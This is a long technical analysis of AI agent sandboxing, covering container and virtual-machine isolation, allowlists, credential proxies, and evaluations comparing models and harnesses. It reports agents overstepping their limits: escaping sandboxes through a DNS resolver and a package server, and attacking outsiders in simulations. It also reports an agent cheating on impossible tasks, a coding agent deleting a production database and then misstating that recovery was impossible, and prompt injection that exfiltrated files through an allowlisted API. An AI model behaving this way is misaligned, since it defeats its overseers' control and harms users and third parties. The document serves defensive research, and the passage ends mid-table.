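
An agent usually needs some of the user's files. The designer can mount a folder, which makes it visible inside the sandbox while the rest of the disk stays hidden. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, can mount a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. The no-delete setting suits a broad request such as "sort out these notes", although the agent can presumably still ruin a file by changing it.

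A link inside a permitted folder can point to a file outside it, so checking the folder's name is not enough. Anthropic warns that the software must follow the link before it checks whether the agent may open the file.

The tightest network rule is no connection at all. Designers who can't accept that use an allowlist, often enforced by a proxy, a program that all traffic must pass through. Wang and Zheng note that one network address can serve several sites, so a filter that checks only addresses may allow traffic to a site that nobody approved. A finer filter can check the site, the page and whether the request reads or uploads something. Encryption hides most of that, so the sandbox has to decrypt the traffic first, and the code inside has to trust a security certificate that the sandbox supplies.

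The right rule can also change during a task. Installing a package needs the network, but running the tests afterwards usually doesn't. Sandlock can withdraw network access when the tests start. It can also split a task into stages with different limits, so that only stages without network access receive text from strangers.

Credentials are safest outside the sandbox. Cowork leaves the user's credentials in the desktop computer's password store and gives the virtual machine a limited token for each session. Anthropic can revoke this token without affecting the user's login. Some other products have a proxy add the credential to outgoing requests, so that the agent can use an account without seeing its key.

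Having a proxy add credentials to an agent's requests prevents theft better than it prevents misuse. In the failing test example, an agent could alter the result on the build server because someone had left a token on the machine. If a proxy added the token to every request instead, the agent couldn't copy it but could alter the result just as easily. The proxy would be another example of Hardy's confused deputy unless it also checked what each request was for.

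### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic sells three products that run code for the user, and it isolates them differently, mainly because their users differ in how well they can supervise an agent. A developer can usually read a command and see that it deletes files, but Anthropic doesn't think an office worker should have to check commands this way.

| Product | Where the code runs | Reach | Cost | Reliance on the user |
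|---|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | A gVisor container on Anthropic's servers | Files in the current session | A short start-up; no lasting workspace and no access to the user's disk | Very little |
| Claude Code | A process sandbox on the user's computer | Reads files; writes only in the project folder; no network by default | Very little delay | The user must understand the commands it asks to run |
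| Claude Cowork | A virtual machine on the user's computer | The folders the user mounts, plus any connected services | A full virtual machine has to start | The user chooses the folders and services |

The container in claude.ai disappears at the end of the session, along with anything an attacker has planted in its files. But an instruction hidden in an agent's lasting memories or project notes returns each time the agent starts, and Anthropic warns that agents are keeping more such memories and notes.

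Anthropic's comparison lists Cowork as not relying on the user. That is right for individual commands, but if a user mounts a folder with every document they own, the agent can reach all of them, and the virtual machine does nothing to reduce that reach.

When Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, requests for the user's approval fell by 84%, because the agent could work freely inside the sandbox's limits. But a privileged process outside the sandbox still decides whether to apply those limits to each command. A persuasive planted prompt or a tired user's approval can get that process to run a command without them.

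The boundary can also take effect too late. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported several flaws in Claude Code, three of which involved code that ran before the user had agreed to anything. In one, an attacker could put commands into a project's settings file, and Claude Code would run them as it started, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic has since changed Claude Code so that it doesn't use a project's settings until the user has agreed.

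### What an allowlist grants

Cowork needs Anthropic's application programming interface (API), the service through which programs use its models, so Anthropic put that service on Cowork's allowlist. An outside party then reported a way to steal data through it. The attacker's file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account. The proxy let the files through because their destination was on the allowlist.

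The virtual machine's isolation held. Keeping the user's credentials outside it made no difference, because the attacker supplied a key. Anthropic had treated its allowlist as a list of destinations. It now treats each entry as permission to use every function the destination offers, which in this case included storing files for any customer.

Anthropic fixed the flaw by adding a second check, which lets a request through to the API only if it carries the session's own token. The check runs inside the virtual machine because, from Anthropic's servers, a request from Cowork looks the same as one from any other customer. However, an agent that took full control of the virtual machine would have a better chance of tampering with a check there than with one outside. Anthropic also noticed that the hypervisor and gVisor, which attackers have tested for years, had been dependable, and that the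 failure was in a proxy it had written itself.

A service can also give an agent the service's own reach. Let F(s) be everything that a listed service s will do for a caller, and R(s) everything that s can itself contact. An agent that only uses the services on its list has all of their functions. If it takes control of one of them, call it t, then

reach = all the F(s) on the list, plus R(t)

The attacker got data out of Cowork without needing a flaw in the API. OpenAI's agents got onto the internet by exploiting a package server that could reach it. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) states the general lesson that an allowlist lets an agent reach anything that can be reached from a listed destination it can take over.

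GitLab, which makes tools for software developers, suggests several fixes for package servers. The owner can block functions that downloads never need, such as administrative controls. The server should be able to contact only the registries it copies packages from. Its traffic normally consists of small downloads that mostly succeed, so staff can set an alert for anything else. If untrusted code can contact an internal service, the owner should protect that service as if it faced the public internet.

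Restricting the server to a few registries would have left OpenAI's agents with far fewer options, but still some. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 caused damage by publishing a package on PyPI, the kind of registry the server would still be allowed to reach. The server's functions therefore have to be limited as well as its destinations, so that it can download from PyPI but not upload to it.

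### Agents that can break out

This approach depends on a hard boundary, which may not hold if a capable agent can find a flaw in its sandbox. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) found that language models can identify and exploit weaknesses that testers put in a container sandbox. In July, OpenAI's agents used flaws that nobody had known about.

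Engineers reply that security shouldn't depend on any single layer. Red Hat designs each layer on the assumption that an intruder has already broken the one above it. Help Net Security's *Breaking out* reports that the researchers who tested container escapes protected themselves in a similar way, running every container inside a virtual machine so that an agent that escaped its container would still be inside the virtual machine.

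Suppose, with invented figures, that 20,000 agents each make one attempt to breach a boundary that fails once in 1,000 attempts. About 20 would get through, and how much a second layer helps depends on whether it fails separately from the first.

| Boundary | Expected escapes |
|---|---|
| One layer | 20 |
| Two layers that fail independently, each once in 1,000 attempts | 0.02 |
| Two layers, where one in ten flaws in the outer layer also opens the inner one | About 2 |

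A modest overlap between the layers makes escape a hundred times more likely than it would be if they were fully independent. In July the overlap was large, because the package server was a way around several of OpenAI's controls at once.

OpenAI drew this conclusion in its August report, which calls for several independent controls on everything that needs protection. The company had begun rebuilding its research environment on 20 July. It required all research sandboxes to run in small virtual machines, at first blocked all their outgoing connections, and later removed the package server from the environment.

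The plan OpenAI published in August assumes that an agent may take over its own sandbox, a supporting service or the machine underneath. Risky code must run in a virtual machine behind two network controls, one at the sandbox and one around the whole cluster of machines. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that such code can still contact. High-risk workloads can't connect to the internet, even through another service. If a task needs web pages, it can use only a store of saved ones. Further controls should keep an agent, or a service it has taken over, from changing the network rules that apply to it. OpenAI also planned to have its own models attack the environment regularly, because people who change one system often open a gap in another without noticing.

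### The failure of 20 September

Less than four weeks after OpenAI published the plan, an agent in training reached the internet again. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) gives OpenAI's account. The agent's task was to find information about the author of a blog post from biographical clues. It had a search tool and an offline copy of the web, and OpenAI meant it to have no live connection.

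The search tool returned unrelated results. The agent tried other search engines but couldn't reach them. It guessed that the task came from a public benchmark, found a copy in the offline store and looked there for the answer, but didn't find it. Then it tested the network. The proxy blocked its direct request to a public chatbot. However, the Domain Name System (DNS) resolver, which looks up website addresses, could still reach the internet, and the agent found a way to pass questions to a chatbot through it. After a test question worked, it sent 18 more. Fourteen contained clues from the task, and four were about ways to search or reach the web.

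The agent did little harm, but it showed that an ordinary request, such as looking up an address, can carry data out, as Lampson warned.

In its safety case, the argument that the run was safe, OpenAI had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. The first assumption was false. The monitoring did produce an alert, but the run didn't stop automatically as OpenAI had expected, which caused confusion about whether it should have. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. Under OpenAI's August plan, staff were supposed to pause an activity if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false.

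The incident is evidence against relying on training alone. OpenAI says its reward signal already penalised this behaviour correctly, yet the agent did it anyway. The rebuilt boundary did not prevent it either. OpenAI responded by adding blocks at two independent layers, which suggests that the address service lacked the double protection described in the August plan.

OpenAI abandoned that model's training and paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It then sent teams of agents to attack the research environment. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying these agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own settings. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and communicated across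 boundaries that should have separated them. OpenAI fixed what they had found and resumed training on 1 October.

One of the flaws was in Brotli, a common data compression tool. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), Brotli's source code had contained a fix since February, before anyone knew the flaw was a security risk, but there had been no new release. A company that installed every official update would still have had the flaw in September.

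OpenAI reported finding no way for agents to get online that was both trivial to use and hidden from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that take some effort, or easy ones that a monitor would notice, so the claim depends heavily on the monitors. The Straits Times also reports that METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

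The repeated escapes do not refute the case for limiting reach, since nobody who makes that case has offered a better option than adding layers and repairing them. But they mean an agent's owner shouldn't treat q as close to zero just because a virtual machine is in place. An uncertain boundary makes it more important to keep L small by leaving nothing valuable within reach of an escaped agent.

### What isolation costs

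Most obviously, limiting an agent's reach makes it less useful. An agent in claude.ai's container can't open the user's files or return to its workspace a week later. OpenAI gave its sandboxes a package server because the agents needed software. In August, OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it checked its safeguards with smaller runs. If no boundary seems adequate, a developer may have to withhold the product, as Anthropic did in April when it judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release.

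Isolation can also encourage the behaviour it guards against. OpenAI's agents probed more in training when a tool or connection was missing. On 20 September the agent had a poor search tool, no live internet and a question it couldn't answer. A developer who closes the network but keeps the tasks that need it makes each attempt to get around the restriction less likely to succeed, but may increase the number of attempts. The developer therefore also has to check that each task can be done inside the sandbox.

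Strong isolation can make a product less reliable. In the first version of Cowork, the whole agent ran inside a virtual machine. The design was unusually strict because no component outside the machine had the authority to grant an exception. But if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork didn't work at all. Anthropic then moved the agent's loop out of the virtual machine and kept the code the agent executes inside it, so Claude can now respond to the user and help find the fault when the machine fails to start. Anthropic says the change reduced security only slightly, because the virtual machine still controls which files and connections the code can use.

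Anthropic also moved some connectors, small programs that link the agent to other software on the computer, out of the virtual machine. They were hard to inspect there and tended to break when the virtual machine was updated, and some had to communicate with programs on the host anyway. This looks like the larger concession, because the agent can now call programs that the sandbox doesn't confine. Anthropic treats connectors like any other software a user installs and lets administrators decide which to allow.

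Isolating an agent also makes it harder to monitor from outside. Many companies run endpoint detection software, which checks each computer for signs of an intruder. When their security teams tried Cowork, they found that this software could detect that a virtual machine was running but not what happened inside it. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. Staff can still monitor the traffic that leaves the machine, which is how the UK's AI Security Institute caught its agents in July, but they would miss an agent damaging a file inside its own workspace, because that produces no such traffic.

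### Grading a sandbox

"Sandboxed" can describe anything from a read-only folder to a separate machine. The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, which Coder's chief executive used to judge OpenAI's test environment, tries to make the word more exact. Its seven layers are isolation of the code, limits on resources such as memory, files, network, credentials, control of actions, and logging. The explanations by georgebuilds and in TechRadar give the steps of its scale for strength:

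| Score | Enforcement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | An unrestricted connection |
| 1 | The code can ignore the limit | A setting that asks programs to use a proxy |
| 2 | Software that the code can't bypass from inside, but that an operator can reconfigure | A proxy that all traffic must pass through |
| 3 | The kernel applies the limit, and nobody can undo it while the program runs | Kernel rules that block chosen system calls |
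| 4 | The thing to protect isn't in the sandbox | No network device, or a credential kept outside |

An instruction in a prompt could score no more than 1. A score of 4 comes closest to a boundary that limits an agent's reach whatever the cause, because even a very skilled agent can't use a connection that doesn't exist.

The separate scores show gaps that a single label would hide. georgebuilds gives E2B, a cloud service that runs agents' code, a 4 for isolation because it uses small virtual machines, but only a 1 for credentials because the agent can read them. Claude Code gets a 3 for isolation and also a 1 for credentials. Both therefore fail the taxonomy's rule for data theft, which requires at least a 2 each for files, network and credentials.

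Users can combine products and take the higher score for each layer. For instance, adding a tool called Warden to E2B raises the credential score to 2 and meets the rule. But the combined score is accurate only if the two products fit together without creating a new weakness, and in Anthropic's experience, the flaws appeared in the parts built around the standard ones.

A system can also satisfy the rule and still leak data. Cowork would have passed even when an attacker could take files out of it through Anthropic's API. The user's credentials and the files outside the mounted folder were not in the virtual machine at all, which merits a 4 on each of those layers, and a proxy enforced the allowlist, which merits a 2. The taxonomy has a second score, for granularity, that distinguishes a simple allowlist from separate rules for each resource, and Anthropic's repair would have raised it. But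 the rule for data theft, as TechRadar describes it, depends only on strength.

Coder's chief executive noticed two other omissions. No layer covers what to do after containment fails, such as shutting down the agent or replacing stolen credentials. The logging score measures whether records exist and how hard they are to alter, but not how soon a person sees them. On 20 September the agent kept running for two and a half hours after the alert reached a reviewer. The taxonomy includes a program that tests a working sandbox directly, but nearly all of its published scores come from the products' documentation.

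## What changes when the model changes and when the harness changes

A developer can limit an agent's reach without knowing why the agent misbehaves. Deciding what else to fix is harder, because it depends on whether a different model would have behaved better in the same harness, or the same model in a different harness. Several tests published in 2026 help answer these questions by changing the model, the harness or the task while keeping most other things the same.

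### OpenAI's production harness

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises systems outside its task while it works on ExploitGym. It compared the light, generic system prompts it uses for research models with the harness and system prompt from one of its products. In preliminary experiments, the product's harness and prompt could cut the tendency to compromise outside systems to less than 1% of its baseline.

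That is a very large effect, but OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, so nobody can tell which one mattered. The Codex prompt adds a stated limit by encouraging the model to stay within bounds. If the prompt caused most of the improvement, the improvement depends on the model continuing to follow it. OpenAI also names the ChatGPT harness in one part of its report and the Codex harness in another, apparently for the same test.

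"Less than 1% of baseline" is a relative figure, and OpenAI gives neither the baseline nor the number of runs. With a baseline of 50%, up to 0.5% of runs could still end in a compromise. The number of runs matters because after n independent runs without a compromise, a tester can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. Showing that a rate had fallen from 20% to under 0.2% would take about 1,500 such runs.

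Codex also has an auto-review mode, in which a second model reviews tool calls that need elevated permissions before the harness runs them. The reviewer can block a risky call or ask the user to confirm it. Unlike a prompt, it can stop an action the agent has already chosen. OpenAI tested the reviewer on records from July and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. But the July agents weren't trying to get past the reviewer, so the test doesn't show how well it would work against agents that were. Agents might try, since the July agents had spent days trying to get past a check that didn't exist.

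### Different models in the same harness

Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues at AISI tested different models in the same harness in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026). They wrote 100 hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Another AI model simulated the result of every command, so the agents could not affect real systems. Astra completed an unrequested attack on an outside party in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

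In November, Järviniemi and colleagues reported results for eight models on this evaluation. They also read the models' reasoning to find out why some agents didn't attack.

| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main stated reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
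| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Rates ranged from 0% to 60% in the same harness, so the model matters a great deal. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored 0%, but Opus 5.5's result is more reassuring because it mostly gave the reason a developer would want for holding back. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to be too difficult, so better tools or more time might raise its rate.

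The models also didn't all treat the simulation as real, so running them in the same harness may not have given them equivalent tests. In 89% of runs, Astra wrote that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for Sol, so part of the gap between them may come from Astra's treating the targets as fake. The newer Claude models suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of runs, so their low rates of misbehavior may overstate how well they would behave elsewhere.

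Whether Astra or Sol is safer depends on where the model runs. Astra was more than four times as likely as Sol to attack in AISI's test, but Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports a simulation of 54,218 tasks in which Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. The flagged actions included changing a deployment script to bypass a safeguard, which is closer to everyday software work than to a hacking contest.

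### One more line of instructions

The standard instructions in the Astra test listed the networks that were in scope, which did not include the public internet. Souly and colleagues then added the line "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" and tested it on the ten scenarios that had most often led Astra out of bounds in early testing. Complete attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs (52%) to 4 of 49 (8%).

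A careful reader would have inferred most of the new line from the list. Such a large fall suggests that many of the attacks depended on an ambiguity, and Astra had sometimes justified attacking by saying that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. The remaining 8% is based on 49 runs, so the true rate in these scenarios could be from about 2% to 20%. The real uncertainty is probably wider because the researchers ran each scenario several times.

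An explicit ban had a similar effect on Mythos 5. When Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the July attack, evidence that the target was a real person did not stop the model in any sample. Adding a section that banned the attack stopped it in 22 of 25 samples. The researchers put the ban in the summary of earlier work that a harness supplies when a run grows too long for the model to read in full. A ban from the user might have worked better, so the 3 failures in 25 samples are not a general rate of disobedience.

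In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked permission for a specific action in 82% of runs. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. The harness gave every question the same automatic reply, which told the agent to proceed using its best judgement. Astra treated this as approval in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting that the reply was probably automatic. Asking is a good habit if somebody can refuse, but in this harness it led to false permission. Replacing the automatic reply with a refusal would take almost no effort and would show how many of the attacks depended on that reply.

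### Possible and impossible tasks

NIST, the US standards agency, describes an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks to measure cheating. Some leading models cheated in a majority of cases, and more capable models generally cheated more.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found no such trend across five models on its hacking tasks. The Decoder reports that the models' cheating rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 and Sol had similar rates, 11.4% and 12.6%, but only Sol attacked outsiders in the later simulation. AISI concludes that training affects cheating a good deal and that capability alone doesn't explain it.

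The results are compatible if capability matters most when a task can't be completed honestly. A better model has less need to cheat on a possible task, but on an impossible one its extra skill can only help it find a way to cheat. This is a hypothesis, since the two groups used different tasks and models, and AISI's automatic monitor may have missed some cases.

One of AISI's tasks was impossible by accident. The model working on it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, and AISI says this could have succeeded if those systems had been less secure. One case can't show how often this happens, but it fits the pattern on OpenAI's message board, where unsolved tasks dominated the discussion.

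### The risk as a product

The tests above suggest splitting the chance of a harmful attempt in two: i, the chance that the intended route is blocked, and s, the chance that the agent then seeks a forbidden one. With q (the chance that an attempt gets through) and L (the loss if it does) as before,

expected loss per run = i × s × q × L

Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. An agent may also take a forbidden route when the intended one is open, perhaps because the forbidden route is quicker. That risk needs a second term, with 1 − i in place of i and its own values for the other factors.

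Impossible tasks raise i, and prompts mostly change s. The network largely determines q, but the model's skill also matters, as AISI showed with a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI built the network with SpecterOps, a US security company, and did not plant any vulnerabilities in it. AISI told the models to take control of part of the network, so the test measured skill rather than disobedience. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that ran to completion, and Sol never succeeded.

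Sol's successors could therefore break into a network that had kept Sol out. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) cautions against generalising from this to real companies, because the network had no human defenders and a set-up error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. The result still shows that a developer can raise q by changing the model without changing the network.

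Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% of tasks are impossible, that 5% of agents with such a task seek a forbidden route, and that 10% of those find one open. The chance of a breach is then 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.1% per run. Over 1,000 independent runs, the chance of at least one breach is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

If the developer cuts any one of the three factors a hundredfold, the chance per run falls to 0.001%, and the total becomes

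1 − 0.99999^1000 ≈ 1%

The arithmetic is the same whether the improvement comes from a better prompt, a closed connection or a check that removes impossible tasks. But more runs can cancel the improvement. After 100,000 runs at the lower rate, the chance of at least one breach is back to 63%, and OpenAI's July test alone involved tens of thousands of runs.

### Agents that share discoveries

These calculations assume that what one agent learns doesn't help another. Suppose instead that all 1,000 agents search for a way out, that getting out takes three discoveries, and that each agent has a 10% chance of making each one. An agent working alone has a 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 chance of making all three, which is again 0.1%. If the agents share a message board, the group needs only one agent to make each discovery, and about 100 agents will make each one.

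Now suppose a better prompt reduces the number of agents that search to about 10.

| Agents that search | Chance of a breach if isolated | Chance of a breach if they share |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 63% | Almost 100% |
| About 10 | 1% | About 28% |

The prompt discourages agents equally in both columns, but sharing removes much of the protection. Ten agents have a fair chance of making all three discoveries between them, even though it is unlikely that any one of them would make all three.

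The July attack, in which different agents contributed different steps, was closer to the right-hand column. METR also found that agents with identical tasks formed teams to solve them or cheat on them. Discoveries also passed between models, as when an agent running on Sol read protected data with a credential it had taken from the board.

Sharing also spoils comparisons between models, as it did in AISI's July test, because a model can use a route it was never inclined to search for. A fair comparison needs a new environment for every run. Deleting the messages between runs may be difficult. On 20 July, for example, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used to communicate.

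### How long a repair lasts

Which factor a developer lowers makes no difference in a single run, but it matters over many runs because some causes of a breach persist after the repair. Irregular's test network was online by mistake, and closing that connection removes the fault for every model. But an agent that searches for ways out will test the next boundary too. OpenAI's agents found a new way out within days of the July rebuild, and in September another agent got out through the service that looks up web addresses.

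Wrong connections also recur, because people keep changing systems and making mistakes, but an agent's tendency to search affects how soon a mistake does damage. Suppose a mistake opens a gap that a searching agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding, and the company runs 1,000 isolated agents a day. On average, one finds the gap after two days if half of them search, and after 200 days if 0.5% do. An auditor who checks the network every month would usually find the gap before an agent does if 0.5% search, but rarely if half do.

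Alignment training affects a model's behavior in every harness, but the next model may behave differently. Astra came after Sol but attacked more often in AISI's test. A production prompt helps only in runs that include it, and OpenAI's research runs often don't.

| Repair | Factor it lowers | Where it stops helping |
|---|---|---|
| Removing impossible tasks | i | Tasks that nobody has recognised as impossible |
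| Production harness and prompt | s, and perhaps q | Runs that don't use them |
| Alignment training | s | Later models, unless their training works as well |
| Closing a connection | q | Other connections |
| Removing credentials and data | L | Anything valuable that the task still needs |

A developer who thinks the model caused an incident has to expect further attempts in places nobody has checked. A developer who blames a misconfigured network connection can justify a narrower repair, but only if the agent would have stayed within its task had its instructions been clear. In replays, evidence that the target was off limits often restrained Opus 4.7 but not Mythos 5, so fixing the network alone is less adequate for Mythos 5.

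### Whether the two causes can be separated

Some evidence suggests that dividing the blame between model and environment is artificial. A fault in OpenAI's training environment rewarded probing, which then became a habit of the model. AISI explained its own July incident in both ways. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* quotes the institute as saying that its design choices had enabled the behaviour to some degree. SecurityBrief UK reports that AISI also attributed the behaviour to the agent's persistent pursuit of its objective.

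The effects of the model and the harness are hard to separate in the model's training history. After training, an experimenter can separate them by running the same model in many different harnesses. How the model acquired a habit is a different question from what would stop that habit from doing harm now. The history matters again when the developer trains a successor, since the same leaky environment could teach it the same habit.

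A harder problem is that the causes multiply, so they have no fixed shares. Here are invented rates of attack for two models in two harnesses:

| | Research harness | Production harness |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% | 0.3% |
| Model B | 6% | 0.06% |

Moving from model A in the research harness to model B in the production harness lowers the rate by 29.94 percentage points. If the developer changes the model first, the new model accounts for 24 points, or 80% of the improvement. If the developer changes the harness first, the new model accounts for only 0.24 points, or less than 1%. Both calculations are correct, so calling the model "80% responsible" means little without specifying whether the harness had already changed.

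Ratios avoid this problem here because model B attacks one-fifth as often as model A in either harness, and the production harness cuts either model's attack rate a hundredfold. But with real models, these ratios may not stay constant. Astra was worse than Sol in AISI's simulation and better in OpenAI's, although the two tests measured different behaviour. If the order of two models reverses between harnesses, no single ratio can describe the difference between them.

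### A crossed experiment

Finding out how the causes combine would require varying all of them in one experiment, which none of the tests above does. A crossed experiment would run each model in each harness, on both possible and impossible tasks. Two models and two harnesses would give eight combinations. Varying the system prompt separately from the rest of the harness, which OpenAI's test did not do, would make sixteen.

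The tasks should come in pairs that differ in one respect. For example, a program might have an exploitable flaw in one version and no flaw in the other, with the same instructions for both. The models should ideally share their early training and differ only in the later training that shapes behaviour, so that they are about equally skilled. Every run needs a new environment, the same budget and the same forbidden routes, and no way to communicate with other runs.

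The experimenters should record separately whether the agent looks for a forbidden route, whether it tries one, and whether it succeeds. Counting only completed attacks would confuse s with q, and a model like GPT-5.5 might look obedient when it was only less capable. They could also add a harness that gives an agent credit for correctly reporting that a task can't be done. If attacks on impossible tasks then disappeared, that would show that much of the apparently fixed habit depended on the scoring.

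Other results would justify different fixes. If model A remained five times as likely as model B to attack in every harness, its training would deserve attention even if the production harness made both rates low. If the gap disappeared in the production harness, the developer would have good reason to use that harness in research as well. If both models stayed within bounds on tasks that could be completed, finding the impossible tasks might prevent more harm than changing the model or the harness.

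The main drawback is the number of runs required. By the 3/n rule, showing that a rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs for each combination, or 48,000 for all sixteen. That is a lot for an outside institute, but OpenAI already tests its models at roughly that scale. Combinations with high rates need far fewer runs. The experimenters could also use real machines on a closed network instead of simulated replies, which should make a model like Astra less likely to treat its results as fabricated.

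## Fitting permissions to a broad goal

In comparisons of models and harnesses, the experimenter has already set the agent's limits. Anyone deploying an agent has to set them first, and a broad goal gives little guidance. Least privilege means allowing an agent only what its task needs, but it's unclear from a goal like "get the tests passing" what the agent will need. An agent with too few permissions can't do the work, while one with too many could do it in ways nobody intended.

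Most owners grant too many permissions. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, cite a security vendor's finding that accounts on several cloud services used only 1% of their permissions. They also describe a common type of GitHub token that lets an agent use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can open. The agent needs just two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository.

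People disagree about what a request permits. For *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), which tests agents for unwanted side effects in office work, three volunteers judged whether the task authorised each of 106 proposed changes. They reached a clear majority on only 78. No permission system could have enforced what people wanted for the other 28, because they hadn't agreed on it. Everyday requests may be clearer, since the sample deliberately covered every kind of trap in the test.

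### A deletion that the permissions allowed

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a freeze and told the agent repeatedly not to change anything without his permission. By his public account, the agent then deleted the production database, which held the application's real records, and wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data.

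The freeze was only a stated limit, and the agent's destructive commands worked because it had permission to run them on the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones. An agent confined to a development database can still wreck it, but it can't destroy production records.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* mentions a similar attempt from the company's incident log, in which Claude tried to run migrations (changes to a database's structure) on a production database. Anthropic calls such behaviour overeager, meaning the agent tries to help but takes initiative its user didn't intend.

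### What tight permissions cost

The obvious response is to grant fewer permissions. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this hinders agents by running 12 models, each in a harness, on 89 tasks from the Terminal-Bench benchmark. In the open setting, the agent had administrator rights, a writable disk and unrestricted internet access. In the strictest setting, it had no administrator rights, could write only to a small workspace, and could reach only allowlisted network destinations.

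Under the strict policy, every model's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost of a task rose by 16% to 167%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success but the largest rise in cost. For GPT-5.6 Luna, removing administrator rights alone lowered success from 71.9% to 56.6%, and adding all the other restrictions lowered it only to 53.9%. An owner could therefore keep most of the network and file limits on Luna with little further loss of success, although small differences are unreliable with only three runs per task.

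Only seven of the 89 tasks became impossible under the policy. The benchmark's own solutions still worked for 50, and Davidovich and colleagues wrote new solutions that complied with the policy for the other 32. An owner who saw the usual solution fail on one of those 32 might have concluded that the agent needed more access, when it only needed a different solution.

A faulty scorer caused some of the measured loss. On one task, every agent failed under the strict policy because the scorer rejected valid solutions. After the researchers repaired it, the success rate was 80.6%.

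### Asking the user

Approval prompts postpone each permission decision until the agent knows what it needs. Claude Code users accepted about 93% of these prompts when Anthropic first reported the figure, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it receives.

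Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Partway through a coding session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue. The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own code at stake, so developers may be more careful in their own projects.

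Frequent prompts also lead people to switch the protection off. Anthropic reports that almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions start with all permission checks bypassed.

A default sandbox reduces the number of decisions users have to make, and in Claude Code it cut permission prompts by 84%. According to Anthropic, experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users do, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. Interrupting can catch an agent that is drifting off course, but it comes too late to prevent a deletion that takes one command.

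It may also help to ask users to approve a plan, since it shows how the agent intends to reach a broad goal rather than just one step. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, though they may reject many plans for being poor rather than dangerous.

### Reviewing actions automatically

Claude Code's auto mode replaces the user's approval with a second model's. Read-only actions and edits to files inside the project go ahead without review. The second model reviews nearly everything else, including shell commands and web requests. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to approve an action.

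The review has two stages. A fast filter gives a yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it blocks an action, the model considers the same record again, this time reasoning step by step, and can reverse the decision.

| Anthropic's test | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
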